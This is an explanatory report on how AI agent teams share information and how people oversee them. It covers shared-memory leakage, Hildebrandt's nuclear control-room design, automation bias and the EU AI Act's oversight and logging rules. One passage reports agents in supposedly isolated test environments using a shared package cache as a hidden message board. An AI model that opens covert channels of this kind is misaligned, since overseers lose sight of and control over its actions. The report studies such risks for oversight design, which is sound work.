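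Both agents of the GPT-6 Astra pair got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs when the four agents shared one store, but in none when each agent had a private store. A second researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and found a drop from 47 of 50 runs to none.

No runs succeeded with private stores because the design gave neither agent another way to get the other's value. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much privacy would hurt the performance of a team whose members can ask each other questions. The 49 successes are more informative because the agents found and used each other's work without anyone telling them it was there. With private stores, the agents still saved their results, and they checked the store more often even though the other agent's value could never appear there.

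The agents also needed to be told to recheck the shared store. When the researchers removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting", the pair's successes fell from 49 to one, and from 47 to none in the second version. The agents looked once at the start, when the store was empty, and didn't look again after their partner saved something. Agents may likewise never see a rule that an operator posts in a shared file while they are working. Telling them to reread the file before any irreversible action would help.

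Shared memory can also expose private commands. In 501 runs across both versions of the experiment, an agent saw another agent's entry listed in the store. In 493 of those runs, an agent read another agent's entry. If the coder saves a note about the audit in a store the whole team uses, the others will probably read it.

Agents can communicate even through storage that was not meant for messages. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's test environments, which were meant to be isolated from each other, used a shared cache of software packages as a message board. The evaluation group METR investigated and counted about 1,200 agents on it.

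### A private order to the coder

Suppose the operator privately tells the shop's coder to leave the customer table alone because of the audit, and the lead then orders the coder to add a column to it. The leak rates from the experiments don't measure how likely the coder is to mention the audit, because the negotiating agents represented different interests and could use their private facts to argue for a better deal, while the coder and the lead share a goal. But the coder is under similar pressure, because the secret is its true reason for refusing the order. It may also trust the lead and explain more than it would to a rival.

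The tests of authority apply only partly to the coder. The agents Yang and colleagues tested saw each user's rank, and in the first test they saw all the requests together. But the coder receives the two orders at different times, and by the time the lead writes, the operator's order may remain only in a summary.

The operator can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing the rule but not the reason for it. For example, the operator can tell the whole team that nobody may alter the customer table until Thursday, without mentioning the audit. The lead can then plan around the rule, and no agent has a secret to leak. This applies the idea behind MNC to commands, since each agent gets only the information it needs for its work.

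Sometimes the rule itself would reveal the secret, for example if the operator wants the coder to check the lead's work without the lead knowing. The operator then has to use a private command. The operator should give the coder a true answer it may use if the lead asks what it is doing, and keep the instruction out of shared files and memory. If a leak would do serious harm, it is safer to give the job to an agent outside the team that cannot message the lead.

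## A proposal for nuclear plant operations

People may message a single agent to keep the message secret, but also because the whole team may answer a message sent to everyone. Hildebrandt (2026) designs a system around this second problem in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*. His example is a set of chat rooms where nuclear power plant staff and several agents monitor the running plant together.

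The agents only advise, and people keep command of the plant. The agents can look up plant readings, alarms and procedures and, where permitted, read transcripts of the operators' conversations. Each agent has a narrow duty. The alarm monitor reports changed alarms and doesn't infer causes unless asked. The procedure agent finds the relevant instructions but needs current readings before it may claim that the plant meets their conditions. A coordinator prepares briefings, and a safety reviewer challenges claims that lack evidence. Hildebrandt thinks that in many cases agents should start with read-only access, which is an enforced control.

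### Why delivery is a design choice

Unlike people in a meeting, agents can't hear that a colleague has begun to answer. Each agent writes its reply from a snapshot of the conversation supplied by the software, and doesn't see anything that happens in the meantime. A reply takes from seconds to minutes, according to Hildebrandt's conference abstract. Choosing who receives a message therefore also determines how many agents will answer, in what order, and how old their information will be.

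Hildebrandt describes three options:

- **Broadcast delivery** sends the message to every agent. It suits parallel exploration, when the operator wants several views and can accept some repetition.
- **Manual delivery** sends it directly to one agent. It suits work where the order matters, where a person needs to set the pace, or where the answer may influence an operating decision.
- **Directed addressing** asks one specialist for a reply without waking the rest of the room.

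The last two overlap, since one agent answers in both. A private command differs from a named-agent command in whether the other agents can read the message later, and Hildebrandt doesn't specify this.

### A changed alarm in each mode

Suppose a pump supplying water to the steam generators stops at 10:14. The alarm monitor reports the stoppage to a room it shares with the procedure agent, a pump specialist, the coordinator and the safety reviewer.

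Under broadcast delivery, the other four agents start work at once. At 10:15 an operator starts the standby pump. At 10:16 the specialist recommends starting it, which was good advice when the agent began writing but is now out of date. The procedure agent recommends reducing power instead. The coordinator started at the same moment as the others, so its briefing mentions neither recommendation. The operator now has four new messages to read. Hildebrandt calls this a response pile-up. It gets worse if the agents then answer each other.

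Just reading the agents' output could take too long. *Scenario 3*, Hildebrandt's earlier sketch of an alarm flood, assumes that five agents each write 200 to 400 tokens. That is roughly 750 to 1,500 words in total, which would take three to six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while the alarms continue.

With manual delivery, the operator has the alarm monitor verify the signal, passes the confirmed reading to the procedure agent, and then turns to the pump specialist. By then the standby pump is running, and the specialist's snapshot can include that. The operator gets one answer at a time but has to wait for each. *Delivery Modes*, also from Hildebrandt's notes, gives an example in which five agents that need eight seconds each take 40 seconds one after another and about eight seconds in parallel. The operator also has to forward every message during the busiest minutes of the shift.

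Directed addressing is the fastest way to settle a single point. The operator asks the specialist whether the standby pump is available and gets one reply. But the operator has to know which agent to ask, and if the procedure agent has a caution about restarting pumps, the operator won't get it, because the question went only to the specialist.

*Scenario 3* combines the speed of a broadcast with the order of manual delivery. All the agents analyse the alarm in parallel, but the software holds their answers and releases them in sequence, starting with what the procedure requires, followed by the likely cause and then an overall assessment. Other specialists report only on request. Plant readings can change while the software holds an answer, so the last one released most needs checking against current readings. Parallel work also mixes the agents' log entries together, so an investigator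 has to separate them to follow any one agent.

### Remedies for silence, old information and conflict

An operator who hears nothing from the procedure agent can't tell whether it has nothing to add, never received the alarm or has crashed. Hildebrandt therefore has agents send a pass message when they decide not to contribute. The message gives a reason, for example that another agent has already answered or that the evidence is insufficient. The software logs the pass without prompting other agents to respond to it.

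A crashed agent can't send a pass, so the room also needs to show each agent's status and the times of its last context and last tool result. Otherwise people may mistake an agent's silence for agreement. Passes can also fail when each agent reasonably decides that the alarm is someone else's job, so nobody covers it.

Hildebrandt proposes handling stale answers with timestamps, freshness checks and cancellation of outdated work. In the pump example, the software could compare the time of the specialist's snapshot with the time the standby pump started, and cancel the answer or mark it as old if the snapshot is older. His abstract lists detecting such errors among the problems that still need engineering work.

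When recommendations conflict, the team needs rules about who has authority over what. Under Hildebrandt's rules, the alarm monitor has authority over the reading it has just taken but not the cause of the alarm, and the procedure agent has authority over the procedure's text but not whether the plant meets its conditions. People decide between recommendations. An agent may sound like an expert because its prompt calls it one, so the software should support these limits by restricting each agent's tools and making the evidence visible.

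Separate rooms for alarms, procedures and maintenance keep each agent's context short, but agents in different rooms can form conflicting views of the plant. Those in one room may plan to use a pump that those in another have found to be out of service. To reconcile these views, Hildebrandt proposes that the specialists periodically report to a shared room and that the coordinator compare their accounts. A contradiction can last until the next comparison, so the interval matters.

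For serious events, he suggests a script with fixed phases, such as verifying the signal, checking which procedures apply and comparing explanations. After each substantive turn, a private evaluator judges whether the turn advanced the phase and who should speak next. The evaluator can be a small model, a reviewer agent or a fixed rule. Its judgements stay out of the main conversation so that the operator has less to read, but they must remain open to audit, because an evaluator that chooses the next speaker can also keep an objection from being heard. Without its log, an investigator could see that the safety reviewer never spoke, but not why.

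### Pausing and catching up

The operator can pause the room to inspect the evidence, ask for a summary and then resume with a question to one agent. Hildebrandt describes the pause as a tool for thinking as well as an emergency stop. The plant keeps running during a pause. The agents could keep working too, since his *Glossary* defines a room pause as halting the delivery of all agent output. Answers that pile up during a five-minute pause are up to five minutes old when the operator resumes, so the software should recheck or discard them.

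A person who returns after an absence shouldn't have to read the whole transcript. Hildebrandt says they should be able to find out from the room what has changed, what is newly uncertain, where the agents disagree, what evidence supports the current recommendation, and which decisions a person still needs to make. A decision log would separate choices people made from conclusions agents drew.

Those answers depend on good summaries. The summary "the team recommends starting the standby pump" omits the procedure agent's objection. Hildebrandt wants summaries to keep disagreements, open questions, sources and times, and to separate observations from interpretations. Operators and agents should also be able to correct the summaries.

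### Measuring whether the room works

Hildebrandt proposes replaying past events and simulating alarm floods, delayed readings and agents that time out. He lists seven measures, applied here to the pump.

| Measure | In the pump example |
|---|---|
| Time to detect relevant changes | How soon the room reports that the pump has stopped |
| Unsupported claims | Statements that the standby pump is available, made without a reading |
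| Stale-context rate | Answers that miss the start of the standby pump |
| Unresolved disagreement rate | How often the conflict over reducing power stays open |
| Summary omission rate | How often summaries leave that conflict out |
| Human catch-up time | How long a returning operator needs to understand the situation |
| Ability to identify evidence | Whether the operator can find the reading behind a recommendation |

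Evaluators would also trace individual claims, recording each one's source and age, whether anyone challenged it, and whether later summaries changed it. They could label each turn by its function too. Repeated observations that nobody acknowledges would suggest that the agents are not taking in each other's messages. *Measuring team situation awareness through team communication* is a precedent for this kind of analysis, since it examined what nuclear control-room crews said to each other.

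Hildebrandt does not set passing scores for these measures. A stale-context rate of 2% might be acceptable for routine briefings but not during an emergency. The measures also need a baseline for comparison, such as the same crew working with one agent or none.

### Evidence for a coordinator who checks

Hildebrandt writes in his abstract that he developed and evaluated the mechanisms in a prototype, but he reports no results, so support for the design has to come from other research.

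*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models why a coordinator that checks the agents' work should help. Suppose n agents each supply one part of a briefing, each part is wrong with probability p, the errors are independent, and a single surviving error spoils the briefing. If the coordinator catches a share d of the errors, then

P(spoiled briefing) = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ

If five agents are each wrong 5% of the time and their work isn't checked, 22.6% of briefings contain an error. A coordinator that catches 70% of errors reduces this to 7.3%. The real benefit may be smaller, because agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake, and so can their coordinator.

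Experimental results also favour a coordinator that checks specialists' claims. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that independent agents, whose work nobody checked, amplified errors 17.2 times. *Biological Motifs* puts the corresponding figure for teams with a central coordinator at 4.4 times. These experiments don't compare ways of delivering a message or involve an operator monitoring a plant as conditions change.

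### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic argument for letting the operator set the pace. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, she argues, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. She cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also reports that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source where little happens. Reading agents' messages all shift is therefore a poor safeguard.

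Bainbridge's paper also suggests limits to Hildebrandt's remedies. Plant operators of her time came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to build up a set of predictions and decisions, which took longer than learning the current readings. A catch-up answer might convey the facts in a minute and still leave the operator unprepared to act. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators learn from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it, and the same doubt applies to a very good briefing.

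Some failures happen too fast for discussion. Bainbridge gives the example of a pressurised water reactor, where a failure that happens within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. Agents that take seconds to minutes to reply could help only with slower events.

Later researchers dispute how far the ironies apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews carrying out procedures in a full-scale simulator. The crews were more aware of the situation with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled failures.

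Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the older view. Their earlier analysis of 18 studies found that more automation improved routine work but made people perform worse when it failed, although few of those studies used real operators in complex settings. They object that in the nuclear experiment a valve in the plant failed, while the automation that helped the crews kept working. They add that the awareness test covered which readings were important but not their values, and that with eight crews per condition the study could have missed real effects. The first objection matters most for Hildebrandt's room, because the dangerous case there is an agent that gives wrong advice, which the nuclear experiment didn't test.

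Evidence is also mixed on whether showing operators more of what automation is doing helps them. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three simulator experiments. The added information helped licensed crews when the automation ran individual components, but the experiments found no such benefit when an automated agent carried out procedures and had its own displays. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for making agents transparent and found weak or inconsistent effects on performance, workload and awareness. The sources and timestamps Hildebrandt asks for may therefore help investigators more than they help operators in the moment.

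### Read-back in the control room

Control-room crews already have a way to confirm spoken orders. In an example from *Three-way communication and verification levels*, an unsigned wiki page, the sender says "Trip Reactor Coolant Pump 1", the receiver repeats the order, and the sender confirms the repetition is correct. This is closed-loop communication, which medicine adopted from the military and aviation. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of trauma teams, doesn't count a plain "yes" or "no" as a read-back.

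The practice has some support from medical research. *How to enrich team research in healthcare by considering five theoretical perspectives* reports that it correlates with better performance, such as shorter interruptions during resuscitation. But the correlation could arise because teams that communicate carefully also do other things well.

With read-back, the sender names who must act, and everyone nearby hears the order and the reply. According to *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication*, this helps a team keep a shared understanding of the situation. This supports addressing a message to one agent in a channel the others can read, rather than sending it privately, when the others will need it later. The software can let the pump specialist answer first, then add the exchange to the other agents' contexts without asking them to reply.

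Hildebrandt discusses acknowledgement and the repair of misunderstandings but doesn't include a formal read-back among his mechanisms. Adding one would take little effort, but repeating the command would not be enough, because a language model can copy "check pump 1" perfectly and then query pump 2. A better read-back would name the pump, the reading the agent will take and the question the agent is trying to answer.

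### The case for a single agent

Hildebrandt accepts that one agent is easier to supervise, because it has one voice, one context and one stream of answers. He would use a single agent with good tools for simple questions, and several only when the work divides naturally, as when one agent must watch alarms while another follows a procedure. He worries that a single agent may have too much in its context and blind spots that nobody notices.

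Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a team of agents does better than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that every team design it tested did 39–70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks whose steps depended on each other. Plant procedures also have dependent steps, but a team did better in *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control*, which simulated a reactor shutdown and restart with 26 steps and 66 control actions. Over 100 trials each, a single agent completed 66% of the procedure on average, and a team with a leader, a planner and an executor completed 78%. The first study held the computing budget fixed, so each agent in a team had less capacity, which may explain part of the difference.

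The reactor study doesn't establish that a team of agents is better than a single agent. Each of the team's mechanisms reduced some kinds of failure but introduced others that the single agent never had. The study's agents also carried out the procedure themselves, in a chain of command, whereas Hildebrandt's agents would advise people in a shared room. A completion rate of 78% is far too low for running a plant, which supports keeping agents' access read-only.

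A single agent is easier to supervise but still risky, since people in Microsoft's study often accepted one agent's wrong answers. A second agent that only challenges the first would address that weakness with far fewer messages than a room full of agents. Plants could start with these two agents and add specialists if simulator trials justify them. In those trials, licensed crews should handle the same events with one agent, with a broadcast room, and with a room that releases answers in order. The trials should also include agents that are confidently wrong.

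## European law on oversight and records, applied to commands

Hildebrandt's design is only a proposal, but the AI Act will soon require companies in the European Union (EU) to provide human oversight and keep logs for their AI systems. The requirements apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. The Act is a regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

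The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces the definitions. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and brings it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority. The Act's word "operator" covers both, along with importers and others, so it doesn't mean the person who directs the agents.

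### Which agent teams are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say a system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law, or its provider can intend it for a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, Annex III covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

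The shop's coding team, the simulated town and the beamline team don't appear to fall into any of these areas. A general assistant in workplace chat is harder to classify because that depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider advertises it for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would count those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. A customer can also become a provider. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that this can happen when an organisation creates an agent to sift CVs. The organisation would then have to assess, document and register the system.

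The high-risk rules may or may not apply to Hildebrandt's control room. For critical infrastructure, Annex III covers safety components. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), defines these as parts that serve to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The alarm monitor might meet this definition, while an agent that only writes shift briefings might not. The same amendment moved machinery, which can include robots, out of the ordinary high-risk rules. The Commission must instead add comparable requirements to machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

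Some systems with a listed use are exempt. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, detects patterns in decisions without influencing the human assessment, or does preparatory work. These exemptions don't apply to systems that profile people, and software that scores applicants will normally do so.

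According to Mondaq, the draft guidelines treat agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose as one system, so dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the rules. Freshfields, a law firm, notes an exception for separable parts that do strictly procedural or preparatory work, which might cover an agent that books interviews after people have chosen the candidates. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that ranks candidates, which it counts as high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking.

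The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, expects national authorities to follow them.

### What the three articles require

The text is on the European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages. Article 14 concerns the design of the system. It requires the provider to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

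- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have constraints that it can't override (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). Such constraints are an enforced control.

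Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for monitoring. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. These include the times of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

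Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Overseers need competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, which would be too soon for a company that used them as its logs.

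### Later dates and unfinished standards

The European Union postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Its lawmakers said the main reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and guidance and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

If a provider puts a hiring system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment doesn't specify how this applies to agents, whose behaviour can change with a new model or a few lines of instructions. Replacing the model seems closer to a design change than rewording a prompt does, but this is an interpretation.

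Standards will eventually give companies more detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on subjects including logging and human oversight. Once the Commission has published a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that neither this draft nor a related international standard was final. The Serbian standards body ISS (2026) registered the separate standard on oversight as a new project in March. The Commission must also still issue guidelines on how to apply all three articles.

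### A private change to a screening rule

Suppose a company uses three AI agents to hire warehouse managers. The lead hands out the applications, the screener scores each one against a shared file of rules, and the correspondent rejects anyone who scores below 50. Two people from the personnel department oversee the team. The operator gives the orders, and a colleague reviews the shortlist every Friday.

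On Monday, the operator privately tells the screener to deduct 30 points for any gap of more than a year in an applicant's work history. The shared file stays the same. An applicant who spent 14 months caring for a sick parent drops from 68 points to 38 and receives a rejection that evening.

**Is the command logged?** Article 12 doesn't list commands, senders or recipients. The deduction caused the rejection, so it most naturally counts as one of the events needed to monitor the system. But a provider could argue that a log of every application, score and letter is enough. An investigator with such a log would find a score of 38 where the shared rules give 68, but couldn't tell whether a person had ordered the difference or the screener had malfunctioned.

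A logged command may be deleted before an applicant complains. Article 26 requires companies to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A careful company would keep hiring logs for as long as applicants can bring a claim, subject to data protection law. The company's duty to keep logs doesn't apply if an outside vendor controls them.

**Can the second overseer know of it?** The Act doesn't require a second overseer for hiring. Its rule that two people must separately verify a result covers only remote biometric identification, and has exceptions. None of the three articles requires a company to show every command to every overseer. The Friday review wouldn't reveal the new rule, because the rejected applicants aren't on the shortlist.

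However, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and the colleague can't do that if the scores depend on a rule they don't know about. The better reading is therefore that anyone the company assigns to oversight must be able to find out about such changes. Notifying the colleague or giving them access to the log would be enough. The command could still be kept private from the other agents.

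Article 14 requires a way to halt the system, and the Commission's draft guidelines would treat the three agents as one system. This strongly suggests that the stop has to cover the whole team, although the guidelines are about classification. If the operator stops only the screener, the correspondent may still send the 60 rejections in its queue. In Claude Code, the key that stops one teammate probably wouldn't meet this requirement alone, especially as the lead can restart that teammate.

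The Act doesn't define a safe state. For this team it would plausibly mean that no more letters go out and no application is lost. Halting the agents doesn't undo the rejections they have already sent, so the company also needs a list of the people affected by the deduction so it can reconsider their applications.

The articles place duties on the provider and the deployer, but none on the individual overseer. The provider is at fault for the rejection if the system had no adequate log or stop procedure. The company, as deployer, is at fault if it ignored the instructions, failed to monitor the system or chose an overseer without the necessary training or authority. A company that built the team itself would be both provider and deployer.

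A company that bought the system could still take on the provider's duties by making a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Moving the pass mark within a range the provider allowed for probably wouldn't qualify. A new ground for rejection might qualify, for example if it biased the scores against people who had cared for relatives. Whether the applicant gets compensation, and from whom, depends on law outside the three articles, such as the rules on discrimination and liability.

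### Blaming the nearest person

Within the company, people may still blame an individual. A person close to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers.

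In the hiring example, the colleague fits this description, but the operator doesn't, because the operator wrote the rule that caused the rejections. The company can name the colleague as an overseer, even though the rejected applicants never reached the Friday review and nobody had mentioned the deduction.

The Act could increase this pressure because it requires companies to assign oversight to particular people. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicts that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions.

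A clear command record can protect people as well as expose them. The record would show that the operator ordered the deduction and that the colleague never received the order. If the screener had invented the deduction, the record would help to clear the operator too. This is an inference from the example. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) calls for similar records, mainly so that people can trust the agents. It proposes automatic journals of what agents do and ways to attribute each decision to a person or an agent.

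A record protects an overseer only if it shows what that person could see and do. According to another IAPP article, an organisation chart isn't evidence of oversight. The evidence it lists is a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that should trigger an intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened. If such records showed that the colleague had no access to the rule and no power to halt the letters, the company would find it hard to shift the blame to them.

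### A human in the loop may not be enough

A company could formally meet many of these requirements and still have poor oversight. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. They also point to anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. For example, a reviewer who opens an application and sees a score of 38 at the top is more likely to agree with that score than one who assesses the application first.

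The Act partly anticipates this objection by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively" and by naming automation bias. But authorities will need a way to test for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. An inspector who checked only whether a reviewer had been present would have passed the wrong answers that people accepted in Microsoft's study.

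In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) criticise systems that reduce oversight to a single review step or a nominal approval screen. Their design produces medication instructions for patients and automatically checks them for contradictions, missing warnings and text that is too hard to read. If the checks find a problem, a person has to review the instructions before release. The log records what triggered the review and who is responsible for resolving it. The researchers have not yet tested the design with users.

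A similar check in the hiring team could compare each score with the shared rules and hold any letter whose score didn't follow them. It would have caught the deduction on Monday, before the rejection went out, without relying on the colleague to notice.

### Regulating the interface

Lawmakers could also require specific features on the overseer's screen. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that laws already require such features elsewhere, such as an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Requiring a feature also forces changes to the underlying software, because a stop button is useless unless the software can stop.

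The researchers examined 22 agent systems, including Claude Code, AGDebugger and Magentic-UI. Each was publicly available or publicly documented, interacted with users, worked in several steps and used tools or took actions. Three of the researchers divided up the systems, read papers, watched demonstrations and tried the software where they could. They collected screenshots of interface elements, grouped them by function and identified six design patterns.

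| Pattern | What the user gets | A difficulty the study raises |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step trace of the agent's work | The stated reasoning may not match what drove the agent |
| Control transfer | Ways to interrupt the agent or take over its task | Some actions are already in progress |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also collects less information | People may watch without paying attention |
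| Custom rules | A say in how the agent acts and when it must ask | Rules can be ambiguous or malicious |
| Editable memory | A way to read, correct and delete what the agent has stored | Developers may bury the controls in a menu |
| Sandboxes | A display showing that the agent works in isolation, and whether the isolation is intact | Poor measures could make a broken sandbox look sound |

Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that developers have little commercial reason to add. Many products already show an agent's reasoning because users like it, but few show the condition of the sandbox. They also want independent evaluators to check that each required feature works, and they want user testing to catch rules that backfire.

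Their study shows that most of these features are practical, since products already have them. It didn't test whether the features help people catch errors, and Microsoft's new interface didn't help people do so.

None of the six patterns covers who can see a command. Editable memory comes closest, because the colleague could have found the deduction in the screener's memory if the screener had saved it there. But an operator who can edit the memory can also delete the evidence, so the log would have to keep its own copy. A more useful requirement for the hiring team would be a page that shows every overseer the current screening rules, including any given privately, and who last changed each one.
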